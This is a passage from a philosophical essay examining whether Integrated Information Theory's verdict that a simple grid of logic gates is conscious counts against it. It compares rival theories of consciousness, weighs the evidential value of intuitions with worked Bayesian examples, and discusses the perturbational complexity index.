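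Someone who rejected these reasons as well would have only their own experience left as evidence. Tononi could then no longer cite the cerebellum, because trusting what patients without one say and do is the only way researchers know that these patients are conscious. A thorough debunker would also ask whether Tononi's axioms might seem undeniable even if they were false. If we could trust neither other people's reports nor our own reflection, we would have no facts about experience for a theory to explain, and IIT would have no more support than a theory on which only teaspoons are conscious.

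Anyone who defends Tononi's verdict that the grid is conscious therefore needs an argument that discredits our intuition about the grid without also discrediting people's reports of their experience. They could argue that researchers can check reports to some extent, by showing many people the same image, comparing what they say and seeing whether the answers change when the image does. Researchers can't do this with a grid, so our intuition about it lacks this support. But Tononi's verdict lacks it too, since every report that researchers have checked came from something with a brain.

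## Do rival theories give equally strange verdicts?

Even if our intuition about the grid counts as evidence, it gives us a reason to prefer another theory to IIT only if that theory avoids verdicts that are just as hard to believe. Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States suggests that materialist theories in general may not avoid them. But IIT's scientific rivals are more specific, so we have to check each one separately.

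### Block's two machines

Several of these theories are close to functionalism. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), described two machines that make trouble for it.

The simpler machine fits a toy theory of pain in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes a person say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. For a functionalist, any state that fits this pattern of causes and effects is pain. Block points out that it would be easy to build a device with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" whose two internal states fit the pattern but which would feel no pain.

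A functionalist can reply that the real pattern is far more complicated, but Block's other machine copies all of it. The simplest kind of functionalism describes a mind by a table of rules such as "in state G, on receiving input 17, produce output 191 and go to state M". Block supposes that one such table describes you, and that the Chinese government gives each of a billion citizens a radio and a rule to follow. Satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. An artificial body radios its inputs to the citizens, and the one whose rule applies radios back the output and changes the display.

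For an hour, the body behaves as you would. If functionalism is true, the whole arrangement also feels what you would feel. Block doubts that it feels anything.

### Does Block trust intuition selectively?

Block admits that appeals to this sort of intuition are "notoriously fallible". For example, "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds ungrammatical, but it is grammatical and means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. He therefore proposes a more cautious rule, that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place.

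The grid would not automatically refute IIT under this rule, because IIT's defenders offer evidence for the theory and can explain why a conscious grid would seem lifeless. Block thinks functionalists have no comparable defence. They can't even appeal to the nation's behaviour, because if the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that its designers made it scream whenever you would.

The most serious objection is that Block trusts intuition about the nation but not about brains. He raises it himself, asking whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more plausible as a seat of experience than a crowd of little men. He answers that each of us knows that we have a brain and experiences. This knowledge overrides any doubt about brains, and we have no such knowledge about nations.

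That explains why Block can still believe that brains are conscious, but it does not show that his intuition about the nation is reliable. The brain is the only physical mechanism on which we can check this kind of intuition, and by Block's own account the intuition is wrong there.

Block's better defence does not depend on the bare impression. He imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of our electrons and protons and make them behave exactly like those particles. You settle in their part of the universe, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years consist mostly of them. Block thinks you would still feel pain, because your neurons would work as they always had. The nation is also made up of people, but nothing in it works like a neuron. He concludes that our intuitions partly reflect the reasonable view that our minds depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology.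 This view would also justify some doubt about the grid.

Functionalists can also reply that the nation would run far too slowly to have a mind. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography. A functionalist can then argue that if speed is irrelevant to consciousness, and the nation seems mindless partly because it is slow and enormous, the intuition that it is mindless rests partly on something irrelevant.

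Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the number of people the Chinese nation argument would require. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that the nation would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million members to represent the complexity of a mind. The number is this large if every combined state needs its own rule, since 100 million parts that can each be on or off have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so we may have no useful intuition about it. But if each person did the job of one neuron, 86 billion people would be enough, roughly ten times the world's population. That is impractical, but as *Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out about such difficulties, the case still seems intelligible, so we can ask what functionalism implies about it.

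### Networks of a few neurons

Block's nation is an enormous system that meets the most demanding version of functionalism. Scientific theories usually set a much simpler condition, which a tiny system can meet. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) claims that, for each model it considers, some very small neural network has the required features but is not conscious. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) turns this argument into a test and applies it, along with other tests, to 13 theories.

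Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is the easiest one to draw a strange verdict from. When you look at something, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of your brain. According to Lamme, you become conscious of it only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. If such feedback is enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, sets a more elaborate condition. Specialised processes in the brain compete, and information becomes conscious when the winning process broadcasts it to the others. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) adds that the information must first reach a threshold for "ignition". Doerig and colleagues describe a minimal version in which two outlying neurons connect to a small workspace whose neurons excite each other.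 The stronger of their signals enters the workspace, which sends it back to both outlying neurons. The threshold does not exclude this network, because even a single neuron fires only above a threshold.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if and only if you represent yourself as being in it. For instance, you consciously see red when you register red and also represent yourself as seeing it. If we read this condition literally, a two-stage computer program can meet it. One stage might record that a room is hot, and the other might record that the program is registering heat.

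The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested a related condition in a comment on Aaronson's first post. He thought a theory of consciousness should include self-reflection, in which a higher-level process can interrupt an automatic one, and that a system with more such layers is more conscious. Aaronson's way of attacking IIT also works against this condition. A program of a few lines can start a copy of itself, monitor the copy and stop it if it runs too long. The copy does the same to another copy, and so on for a million layers. If this kind of self-reflection were enough for consciousness, the program would presumably be more conscious than any human. Gowers was not proposing a numerical measure, but his suggestion shows that a theory can rank simple systems above people without using integrated information.

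### What defenders can say

Some theorists accept the result. Lamme, as Herzog and colleagues read him, allows that small networks have an almost vanishing consciousness, and IIT's defenders accept that two interconnected neurons can be conscious. This is consistent, but if fewer than ten neurons are enough, a human brain may contain billions of conscious networks, although a person seems to have only one stream of experience. IIT has an exclusion rule to deal with this, though the rule has strange results of its own. Doerig and colleagues say that global workspace theory still needs a criterion for choosing among the many small workspaces in a brain.

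Others say their condition is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Stephen Grossberg, for example, holds that all conscious states are "resonant", meaning that sensory signals and expectations from memory reinforce each other, but he doesn't claim that all resonant states are conscious. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) likewise finds strong evidence that recurrent processing may be necessary, but considers it unclear whether such processing is sufficient. Such a theory gives no strange verdict about two neurons, but it also can't establish that any particular system is conscious, so it isn't a complete rival to IIT.

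A third answer is that the theory was only meant for brains. Dehaene, for instance, describes the workspace in terms of activity in "higher cortical regions", which a handful of neurons in a dish lacks. This restriction makes sense for a neuroscientist who wants to know why people see a briefly flashed word on some trials and miss it on others. Data from human brains can help answer that question whatever is true of tiny networks.

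But the restriction doesn't make the theory more accurate about simple systems, because it then implies nothing about them. Tononi could likewise restrict IIT to brains, and it would no longer imply that the grid is conscious. Doerig and colleagues also point out that theories based on human anatomy have trouble with unusual brains. They cite a man with a greatly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life, and ask whether an animal without a thalamus could be conscious. If something else could do the thalamus's job, the theory has to specify what that job is, and a very small system might then be able to do it too.

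Doerig and colleagues think this dilemma is common. A precise condition tends to count tiny networks as conscious, while a vague one does not determine which other systems are conscious. Higher-order theories can face either problem, depending on what they mean by a higher-order thought. If any representation of another state qualifies, simple programs have higher-order thoughts. If it has to be a thought in the ordinary human sense, we need to know what makes something a thought before we can apply the theory to an octopus.

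### Adding a complexity condition

Adding a requirement that the system be large or complex doesn't help the theory if size alone can satisfy it. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no obvious reason why this line should be more capable of consciousness than three neurons.

Complexity is harder to exclude from small networks than one might expect. In 1998 Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of it, in a forerunner of IIT. Herzog and colleagues meet its requirements with nine idealised neurons in three groups of three, with only weak connections between the groups. Each neuron stores p bits and so has 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on their first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the next in 50, on the next in 25, and so on. The total time is

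100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

This is less than 200 milliseconds however large p is, so nine neurons can reach a high complexity within the time a brain needs to process a stimulus. Real neurons could not sustain this, because the tenth vote would have to take about 0.2 milliseconds. But a theorist who excludes the network for that reason relies on facts about real neurons that the measure of complexity does not include.

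A theorist could choose a higher threshold, for example by adding to global workspace theory the condition that a workspace must contain at least a million neurons. Experiments on people could not distinguish this version from one that requires a thousand, because the proposed human workspace has far more neurons than either version requires. The only reason to choose a million would be that smaller networks seem unconscious. The theory's agreement with that intuition would not be evidence for the theory, because the theorist had built the intuition into it. Someone who doubted the intuition would have no reason to accept the condition.

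Functionalists have tried similar repairs. Putnam added a rule that a conscious being can't have conscious parts, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single creature in pain. The theory offers no other reason for the rule, and an example from Block shows that it can give the wrong result. Block imagines tiny spaceships with conscious crews taking the place of the particles in your body, while your neurons work as before. A natural version of Putnam's rule implies that you would then stop feeling pain.

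A complexity condition would be more credible if it explained something else, such as why people lose consciousness in deep sleep while their neurons stay active. Researchers could then support it with evidence from people. But they still might not know how much complexity a system very unlike a brain would need to be conscious.

### Copies of a person

Theories that require a particular kind of wiring for consciousness also give strange verdicts about systems that behave just like us. A network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one whose signals only move forward, for instance by giving each moment of processing its own layer. Doerig and colleagues explain that the new network can match the old one's responses as closely as we like. Recurrent processing theory and IIT both imply that an unfolded copy of your brain would feel nothing, even while it described a headache.

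Chalmers argues against such verdicts in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He holds that two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same in enough detail. Cerullo adapts the argument to IIT by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with tiny devices. Each device affects its neighbours as the old neuron did, but gets its instructions by radio from a conventional computer running a program without feedback. By the end, Φ is zero. If IIT is right, your experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded gradually while you kept insisting that nothing had changed. Cerullo finds both outcomes hard to believe.

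This argument depends on intuition too. If we replaced your neurons with citizens carrying radios instead of tiny devices, the same reasoning would suggest that Block's nation is conscious. A functionalist who accepts the argument but dismisses Block's intuition also trusts intuition selectively, and needs a reason to. One possible reason is that the patient starts out as an ordinary person, whose reports we normally believe.

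The table compares the theories on a literal reading, treating each theory's condition as sufficient for consciousness. As an example of a theory about brain anatomy, it includes Rodolfo Llinás's theory that consciousness depends on rhythmic activity in loops between the thalamus and the cortex.

| Theory | Simple system it counts as conscious | Does it rank simple systems above humans? | Behavioural copy of a person |
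|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, with the full human pattern | None, but Block's nation is conscious | No | Conscious if it has the same pattern of internal states |
| Global workspace | Two neurons and a small workspace | No, it has no scale | Conscious if it broadcasts information |
| Higher-order | A two-stage program | No, it has no scale | Conscious if it represents its own states |
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons that excite each other | No, it has no formula for degrees | Not conscious if it has no feedback |
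| Thalamus–cortex loops | None outside brains with these loops | No | Not conscious without the loops |
| IIT | Two interconnected neurons, or a grid | Yes, without limit | Not conscious if it has no feedback |

IIT is the only theory here with a strange verdict in all three columns. But its exclusion rule lets it deny experience to Block's nation, just as it can to the United States, so it avoids a verdict that troubles functionalists. Someone could therefore prefer IIT if they give the most weight to the nation case, or functionalism if they give the most weight to the grid.

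### What is special about the grid

Like IIT, recurrent processing theory implies that a simple circuit has some experience, if feedback is sufficient for consciousness. Global workspace and higher-order theories imply the same until their defenders say what else consciousness requires. A critic who prefers global workspace theory because it does not imply that a grid is conscious is relying on a version of the theory that nobody has yet stated precisely.

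Functionalism does better if it requires the full range of human abilities for consciousness. Like Ann, functionalists then don't need intuitions about circuits to deny that a grid is conscious, but they have to accept that Block's nation is conscious.

The grid's possible ranking above humans is a more specific problem for IIT, because Φ, its measure of consciousness, has no upper limit. A rival theory could face the same problem if it added a similar scale. For example, if global workspace theory held that a system is more conscious the more processes its workspace broadcasts to, a system that sent a single bit to a trillion identical switches might rank above a human brain. But global workspace theorists do not have to adopt such a scale. Rival theories therefore face a less sharp version of the objection that the grid has any experience at all, but the objection that it could have more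 than we do is specific to IIT.

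## How much a counterintuitive verdict should lower confidence in a theory

The grid may still count against IIT to some degree, even if our intuition about it is imperfect and IIT's rivals also imply strange verdicts. To see how much, we can assign numbers to our assumptions and apply Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them, but they show which assumptions affect the result.

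### A worked example

The evidence is that the grid seems unconscious when we think about it. Suppose we give IIT a 30% chance of being true before considering this evidence. If IIT is true, the grid is conscious. If IIT is false, we give the grid a 5% chance of being conscious for some other reason.

We also need to specify how reliable our intuition is. Suppose an unconscious grid would seem unconscious to us with probability 0.95. The probability that a conscious grid would also seem unconscious is disputed. We can start with 0.2, which makes our intuition fairly good at detecting consciousness.

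If IIT is true, the chance that the grid seems unconscious is then 0.2. If IIT is false, the grid could be conscious and seem unconscious, or be unconscious and seem so. Adding the two gives

(0.05 × 0.2) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.01 + 0.9025 = 0.9125

Bayes' rule weights each of these chances by how probable IIT was to begin with:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9125) = 0.06 / 0.69875 ≈ 0.086

The probability of IIT therefore falls from 30% to about 9%. The table shows the same calculation with less reliable intuitions. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if IIT is true divided by its chance if IIT is false, so a ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference.

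| Chance that a conscious grid would seem unconscious | Chance that the grid seems unconscious if IIT is false | Likelihood ratio | IIT afterwards | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9125 | 0.22 | 9% | Aaronson; reflective equilibrium as Ann applies it |
| 0.7 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 24% | Schwitzgebel |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 30% | Tononi; reflective equilibrium as Ben applies it |

Aaronson, Schwitzgebel and Tononi have not given such figures, so their places in the table are approximate. Aaronson treats the judgement that the grid isn't conscious as strong evidence. His claim about meaning would reduce confidence in IIT to zero, because the grid could not be conscious at all. Schwitzgebel thinks common sense is a poor guide to remote cases but not worthless. Tononi belongs in the last row if a grid that can't report or do anything would seem unconscious to us whether or not it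 was. Reflective equilibrium does not favour any row, so Ann and Ben can both use it and end up in different rows.

The calculation does not support IIT, even in the last row. To raise the probability of IIT from 30% to 60%, Tononi would need other evidence that is 3.5 times as probable if IIT is true as if it is false.

### Where the starting figures come from

The starting probability already includes everything else that supports IIT, such as its explanation of the cerebellum. With the middle row's likelihood ratio, someone who starts at 60% ends at 53%, and someone who starts at 10% ends at 8%. Two people can therefore agree on how reliable the intuition is and still disagree about whether IIT is probably true.

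The starting figures must not already include the intuition that the grid isn't conscious. In the example, the grid has a 33.5% chance of being conscious before we consider that intuition, which is 30% from IIT plus 5% of the remaining 70%. Anyone who finds this far too high may already be relying on the intuition. If so, applying the calculation would count it twice.

The 5% also depends on what we expect from other theories. If recurrent processing theory is right and feedback is enough for consciousness, the grid may well be conscious even though IIT is false. If we raise the 5% to 50% for this reason, IIT falls to 13% instead of 9% in the first row, because the intuition now also counts against many of its rivals.

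### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement among many people counts against IIT much more than one person's intuition only if they make their mistakes separately. One intuition lowers confidence in IIT to 24%, and with the figures in the middle row, ten independent ones would lower it to about 2%. But if the grid seems unconscious to all ten people because it has no face and does nothing, they would all make the same mistake, and the other nine intuitions would add little to the first.

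We should be similarly cautious about treating each of IIT's many strange verdicts as separate evidence against it. In *Common Sense as Evidence*, Kelly (2008) considers theories on which tables, banknotes and other inanimate objects don't exist. The implication that there are no twenty-dollar bills may count against such a theory, but the implication that there are no ten-dollar bills adds hardly any further evidence. Kelly compares counting both to testing whether all emeralds are green by using emeralds from a single mine.

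IIT's verdicts on the grid, the ring of XOR gates and Aaronson's matrix circuit all follow from the claim that integrated information is enough for consciousness, so someone who has lowered their confidence in IIT because of the grid should not lower it much further because of the ring. The verdict that a computer could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing follows instead from the claim that integrated information is *necessary* for consciousness, so it could count separately. But if we reject both kinds of verdict only because we take intelligent behaviour as the sign of consciousness, our intuitions still have a common cause.

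Schwitzgebel argues that every theory is bizarre. If he is right, we should expect IIT to have some bizarre consequence whether or not it is true, so finding one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. The intuition about the grid can still count against IIT, because it concerns a particular claim that other theories may not make.

### Moore's finger and Lewis's stare

So far we have assumed that enough evidence could overturn any judgement. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that some judgements could withstand any philosophical argument. Lemos's *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition* quotes a 1919 essay in which Moore points to a finger and says that we all know it is a finger. Moore thought that any argument to the contrary must rest on a premise that is "beyond comparison, less certain" than that judgement.

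Moore later answered Bertrand Russell in the same way. Russell had argued that Moore could not know for certain that he was looking at a pencil, or that another person was conscious. Moore found four assumptions in the argument and agreed with three of them, but he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any of the assumptions.

A critic of IIT can use this argument if they are more confident that the grid is unconscious than that IIT's premises are all true, even if they aren't certain about the grid. Each premise can be plausible even when it is doubtful that all of them are true. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of the six postulates, and treats them as independent, should be only about 53% sure of all six.

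David Lewis met similar resistance when he held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so that talking donkeys exist, though not in our world. Bricker (2014) recounts that even philosophers who used possible worlds in their own work first responded with "incredulous stares" and only later backed them with arguments. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes the stare as a look of sheer disbelief without a counterargument, and Lewis remarked that he did not know how to refute one.

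Lewis still gave the incredulous stare some weight. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, quotes his view that a theory can't deserve belief if it disagrees with too much of what we thought before, though how much is too much is "a matter of balance and judgement". Lewis accepted the disagreement in the case of possible worlds because he thought the theory explained enough to justify it. But in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, Lewis (2000) considered an argument for an extreme conclusion and wrote that it was more credible that the argument had a flaw he could not diagnose than that the conclusion was true. A critic who can't find the mistake in IIT could respond in the same way.

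Nolan doubts that any interesting claim is so secure that we may dismiss every argument against it. For example, he knows that none of his colleagues specialises in Kierkegaard, but he would change his mind if he came across a colleague's books on the subject. He recommends giving common sense significant but not maximum weight.

### Does the grid belong with the finger?

If we know that the grid is unconscious, the calculated probability of 9% or 24% for IIT is too high. Kelly argues that a known fact that contradicts a theory shows that the theory is false, not just less probable. He regularly gets mail at his house addressed to a Frederick Jacobs. To a passer-by, this would be evidence that Jacobs lives there, but Kelly knows who lives in his house and can rightly ignore it. If we knew in the same way that the grid is unconscious, we could ignore the evidence for IIT too.

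Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel like knowledge to the person who has it. In his own case he can explain the difference, since he lives with the people in question and would have noticed Jacobs. Nobody has a comparable way to notice whether a grid has experiences. Lemos would object that people often know things without being able to say how, and that Moore knew he was holding a pencil even while he changed his mind about why this counted as knowledge. But this shows only that a critic might know whether the grid has experiences, and gives the rest of us no reason to think the critic does.

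In addition, many more of our beliefs depend on fingers existing than on the grid being unconscious. If there were no tables or fingers, countless beliefs about different subjects, acquired in many different ways, would be false. Kelly contrasts this with a theory that contradicts only one common-sense belief. If the grid turned out to be conscious, we might have to rethink our views of rocks and computer chips, but we could keep nearly all our beliefs about people, animals and the everyday behaviour of objects.

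Lemos counts a belief as common sense if almost everyone holds it deeply, such as the belief that other people think and feel. Most people have never considered a grid of XOR gates, so a judgement about one doesn't meet this standard. Nolan points out that common-sense beliefs also differ in strength, since we should be surer that there are cats than that extraterrestrials would seem weird to us. The judgement about the grid is more like the belief about extraterrestrials.

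Aaronson compared IIT's postulates unfavourably with the claim that you and I are conscious and his toaster is not. The claim that you and I are conscious is close to Moore's own example, and a theory that contradicted it would be hopeless. The belief that the toaster is not conscious is reasonable, and perhaps very probable, but it is less certain.

### Common sense as a starting point

Guillon separates Moore's appeal to greater certainty from another defence of common sense, on which our ordinary beliefs matter because inquiry has to start from them. Schwitzgebel relies mostly on the second. In his 2021 review of *Combining Minds*, Luke Roelofs's defence of panpsychism, Schwitzgebel says that a reader could reasonably be more confident that electrons aren't conscious than that any clever argument to the contrary is sound, since no argument in this area has the force of a mathematical proof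 or a compelling series of experiments. He takes this position himself, and thinks we may demand compelling grounds before giving up our firmest starting points.

But he doesn't think we should be comfortable in this position. Pointing at a particle and saying it obviously isn't conscious doesn't refute panpsychism, just as Samuel Johnson didn't refute Berkeley's idealism by kicking a stone. Since he expects the true theory to be bizarre too, he suggests we reserve "a sliver of credence space" for panpsychism.

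This is compatible with the calculation, but he would probably choose a lower starting figure. In a comment under Schwitzgebel (2021), *How to Respond to the Incredible Bizarreness of Panpsychism*, he gives materialism as a whole about 50%, and all the views that combine or reject the traditional options a combined 30% or so. If IIT, which is far more specific, started at 5%, the middle row would lower it to about 4%. Its probability would then be low mainly because it is one specific theory among many, and the grid would have lowered it only slightly.

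### Ten times as conscious

The calculation concerned whether the grid has any experience, but Aaronson objects more to the verdict that a large enough grid would be more conscious than a person. It is less clear what our intuition is about in this case. Φ has a true zero, so the theory seems to imply that a grid with ten times your Φ is ten times as conscious as you. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) says he can't call this false because he doesn't know what it means.

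One object can be ten times as heavy as another, but finishing positions in a race don't allow such comparisons because they only put the runners in order. Some features of experience do allow them. For example, one tone can sound twice as loud as another. Pautz (2019) goes through the features that IIT might be measuring in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* The table combines his two discussions.

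| What the "amount" might be | Why Pautz rejects this reading |
|---|---|
| The number of experiences | IIT's defenders wouldn't say that the grid has ten times as many |
| Intensity, such as loudness or brightness | Tononi says that you can be highly conscious while staring at a blank wall, which is not an intense experience |
| Complexity of what is experienced | The experience of a blank wall is simple too |
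| Information in the experience | Even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many possibilities |
| Determinacy, or how specific the experience is | This has a maximum, and Φ has none |
| Access, or how much of the experience is available for thought and action | This has a maximum too, and the grid can't think or act |
| Repertoire, or how many different experiences the system could have | It can change while the present experience stays the same |
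| Something we can't grasp, because we are stuck with our own amount | Tononi and Koch say that our own amount varies |

Determinacy and access both have upper limits, because a colour can't look more specific than one exact shade, and you can't take in more than the whole of a simple experience. These limits count against them, even though both may decline when people are drunk or drowsy, as Tononi and Koch say the level of consciousness does.

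In 2008 Tononi wrote that consciousness increases with the number of states a system can discriminate (its repertoire), which has no obvious maximum. Pautz asks us to imagine losing our sense of smell without noticing, while looking at a white screen. Our repertoire would shrink, so on this reading we would become less conscious even though our experience had not changed. Drowsy people are also a problem, because they can presumably still have all the usual colour and smell experiences, yet Tononi and Koch count them as less conscious.

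In a reply that Horgan published, Garrett Mindt, who was more sympathetic to IIT than Pautz, suggested that consciousness may come in degrees, that it would be odd if humans were at the top of the scale, and that we can't imagine other degrees because we experience only our own. Pautz compares this to the position of a species that has only ever seen one shade of red and so has no notion of colour in general. But if our own level rises when we wake up and falls when we drink, we aren't in that position, and we should be able to say what rises and falls.

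The complexity reading may give IIT's defenders a better answer. Pautz treats the experience of a blank wall as simple, but Tononi thinks it is full of spatial structure. IIT 4.0, which came after Pautz's articles, defines Φ by adding up structure of this kind. "Ten times as much consciousness" could then mean ten times as much structure in the experience. The grid might experience an expanse of empty space with a far more detailed layout than our visual field. That is still strange, but it doesn't imply that the grid has a richer life than ours in any sense we ordinarily care about. IIT's defenders would also have to show that the same kind of structure diminishes when people become drowsy.

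Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a grid can be more conscious than a person. We can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much this counts against IIT until "more conscious" has a settled meaning, because we would need to know how likely the claim is to seem false if it is true, and that depends on what it means. Someone who finds the claim absurd may be thinking of a grid that understands more or feels more intensely than a person. IIT implies neither, so the intuition could be correct and still not count against the theory.

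The lack of a clear meaning for "amount of consciousness" does not protect IIT, though, because it affects favourable evidence as well. Pautz imagines researchers finding that a drunk person's Φ has halved. IIT predicts that the person's amount of consciousness has also halved, but nobody can check this without an independent idea of what that amount is. He compares IIT to a theory on which Φ measures a system's "bling-value", where bling-value is never explained.

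### When elegance outweighs strangeness

Despite this objection, Pautz would consider accepting a theory with strange verdicts if it was elegant and fitted the data from humans. Kelly thinks people come to accept scientific theories they had disbelieved mainly when those theories make surprising predictions that turn out to be true. Suppose confidence in IIT has fallen to 9%, and IIT then predicts a result that has a 90% chance of occurring if IIT is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If researchers find that result, confidence in IIT should rise to about 63%. But a version of IIT that applies only to brains would predict the same result in human subjects, so the result would support it just as strongly. Such a success could make the general approach probable without showing whether it applies to the grid.

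To choose between the two versions, we would have to appeal to something like simplicity. Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that physicists do this too. Common sense says that two events, such as a piano recital and a baseball game, either happen at the same time or don't. According to special relativity, the answer depends on the observer's motion. The neo-Lorentzian view makes the same experimental predictions as special relativity but keeps an absolute fact about which events are simultaneous. Most physicists and philosophers reject this view because the added fact makes no observable difference. They therefore trust a philosophical preference for simpler theories more than they trust common sense about time.

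A defender of IIT can argue that the restriction to brains is a similar addition, since no experiment on people could reveal it. This would give the unrestricted version a higher starting probability in the calculation than the restricted one. The comparison with relativity is imperfect, because IIT has competitors besides its brain-only version, and theories that explain consciousness by what a system does may be just as simple. IIT is also less elegant than its short statement suggests, because the definition of Φ involves many choices. Pautz himself notes that one can question whether there is currently any reason to believe IIT, because the brain measure offered in its support may not be directly related to Φ.

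## Can a theory of consciousness be tested without intuitions?

To accept IIT's verdict on the grid, we would need evidence for the theory that outweighs our intuition about the grid. In a comment under his first post, Aaronson asked what evidence could convince him both that potato-chip bags have some property and that this property is what he had always meant by "consciousness".

Peli Grietzer answered by imagining a simple theory that correctly derives people's experiences from their brain activity and also attributes experiences to potato chips. Aaronson doubted that anyone could find one. He argued that calculating whether a system is thinking about roses would require a mathematical definition of the concept of a rose, and he didn't see how to get one without referring to the brain state we wanted to interpret. Grietzer replied that physicists have no mathematical definition of throwing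 a ball into a hoop either. Researchers could start with how experiences resemble and differ from one another, and look for the same pattern among brain states. They could then alter people's brains with drugs or stimulation and check the theory's predictions against what people report. IIT's account of why space feels extended is an attempt at the first step.

Chalmers set a similar standard in a comment on Aaronson's second post. He said we should accept a theory, whatever it implies about non-human systems, if it is the simplest theory that predicts all the clear data about consciousness, especially our own experience. He did not think IIT had met this standard, because nobody was close to measuring a person's complete brain state, calculating the experience that IIT predicts and comparing it with the actual one. Nobody is close now either. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has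 calculated Φ for any real physical system.

### From brains to grids

If a theory of consciousness succeeded when tested on people, it would become more probable, which would support its verdict on potato chips, since that follows from the theory. Grietzer pointed out that parts of cosmology and quantum mechanics also have untestable implications about things nobody had in mind when physicists first asked why balls fall.

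But evidence from people supports every theory that makes the same predictions about people, including theories that disagree about potato chips. Compare two formulas:

y = x

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The formulas y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both give 1, 2 and 3 when x is 1, 2 and 3. When x is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 514. Measuring more precisely at 1, 2 and 3 can't show which formula is right. Normally we would bet on the simpler one and then measure at 10. Experiments on people are like the measurements at 1, 2 and 3, and nobody knows how to measure whether the grid of logic gates is conscious, as IIT implies. The choice between IIT and a version of it that applies only to brains therefore depends on how probable each was to begin with.

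The verdict on the grid also requires integrated information to be sufficient for consciousness in any system. As Schwitzgebel pointed out, a feature that accompanies consciousness in humans might not be enough without the other features humans have. Researchers can vary some of these, for instance by studying people with brain damage or under different drugs, and the general claim gains support as more of them turn out not to matter. But everyone they study has living neurons, so these studies can't test whether integrated information is sufficient without them.

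Tononi and Koch argue that we need a theory because knowing which brain activity accompanies consciousness helps little in deciding whether preterm infants, other species or machines are conscious. That is a good reason to want a theory that covers cases we can't check, but it doesn't make the theory's extrapolations to those cases any more reliable.

### The echo of a magnetic pulse

IIT's best-known practical success is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Researchers hold a magnetic coil against a person's head and deliver a pulse that makes a patch of the cortex fire. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads over the next fraction of a second. The researchers then make a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment, with a 1 where the response is significant and a 0 elsewhere.

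PCI measures how hard this table is to compress, adjusted for the proportion of 1s. If only one place responds, nearly every row is empty and the table compresses well. It also compresses well if every place responds the same way, because a computer can store one row and an instruction to copy it. PCI is high only if the response reaches many places and differs between them. These two conditions correspond loosely to IIT's requirements that a conscious system be integrated and specific.

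According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of the results, in people who are unconscious because of deep sleep, anaesthesia or brain injury, the response stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people it spreads further and varies more. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake and resting.

People anaesthetised with ketamine don't respond to anything, yet their PCI stays about as high as when they are awake, and they describe vivid dreams afterwards. So PCI doesn't just measure whether a person can respond.

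In 2016 a team led by Silvia Casarotto chose a PCI cutoff of 0.31 using data from 150 people who could report their experiences, either at the time or afterwards. The cutoff separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions perfectly, but the team had chosen it to fit those people. When they tried it on patients, PCI exceeded the cutoff in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show occasional signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show none. Those nine may be conscious but unable to show it.

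The researchers got these results without relying on intuitions about logic gates. They did have to trust what people said about their own experiences, but both sides in the dispute over the grid trust such reports.

However, PCI is not an estimate of Φ. Calculating Φ requires considering every state the brain could be in, treating them all as equally likely, and finding what is lost when the system is divided. PCI records how a brain responds to one kind of stimulation, without dividing the system. Barrett and colleagues therefore call measures of this sort proxies rather than approximations. An approximation gets closer to the true value as researchers put more work into it, whereas a proxy is a different quantity that they hope will rise and fall with the one they care about.

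Barrett and colleagues also distinguish two forms of IIT. Strong IIT identifies experience everywhere with the quantities in the theory's formulas. Weak IIT is only a search for measurable features of brain activity that help explain consciousness in particular circumstances. The PCI results support weak IIT just as well as strong IIT, and arguably global workspace theory too, since a brain that broadcasts information widely should also produce a widespread and varied echo. Barrett and colleagues still give IIT credit for PCI, because they find it hard to imagine anyone developing the measure without some version of the theory.

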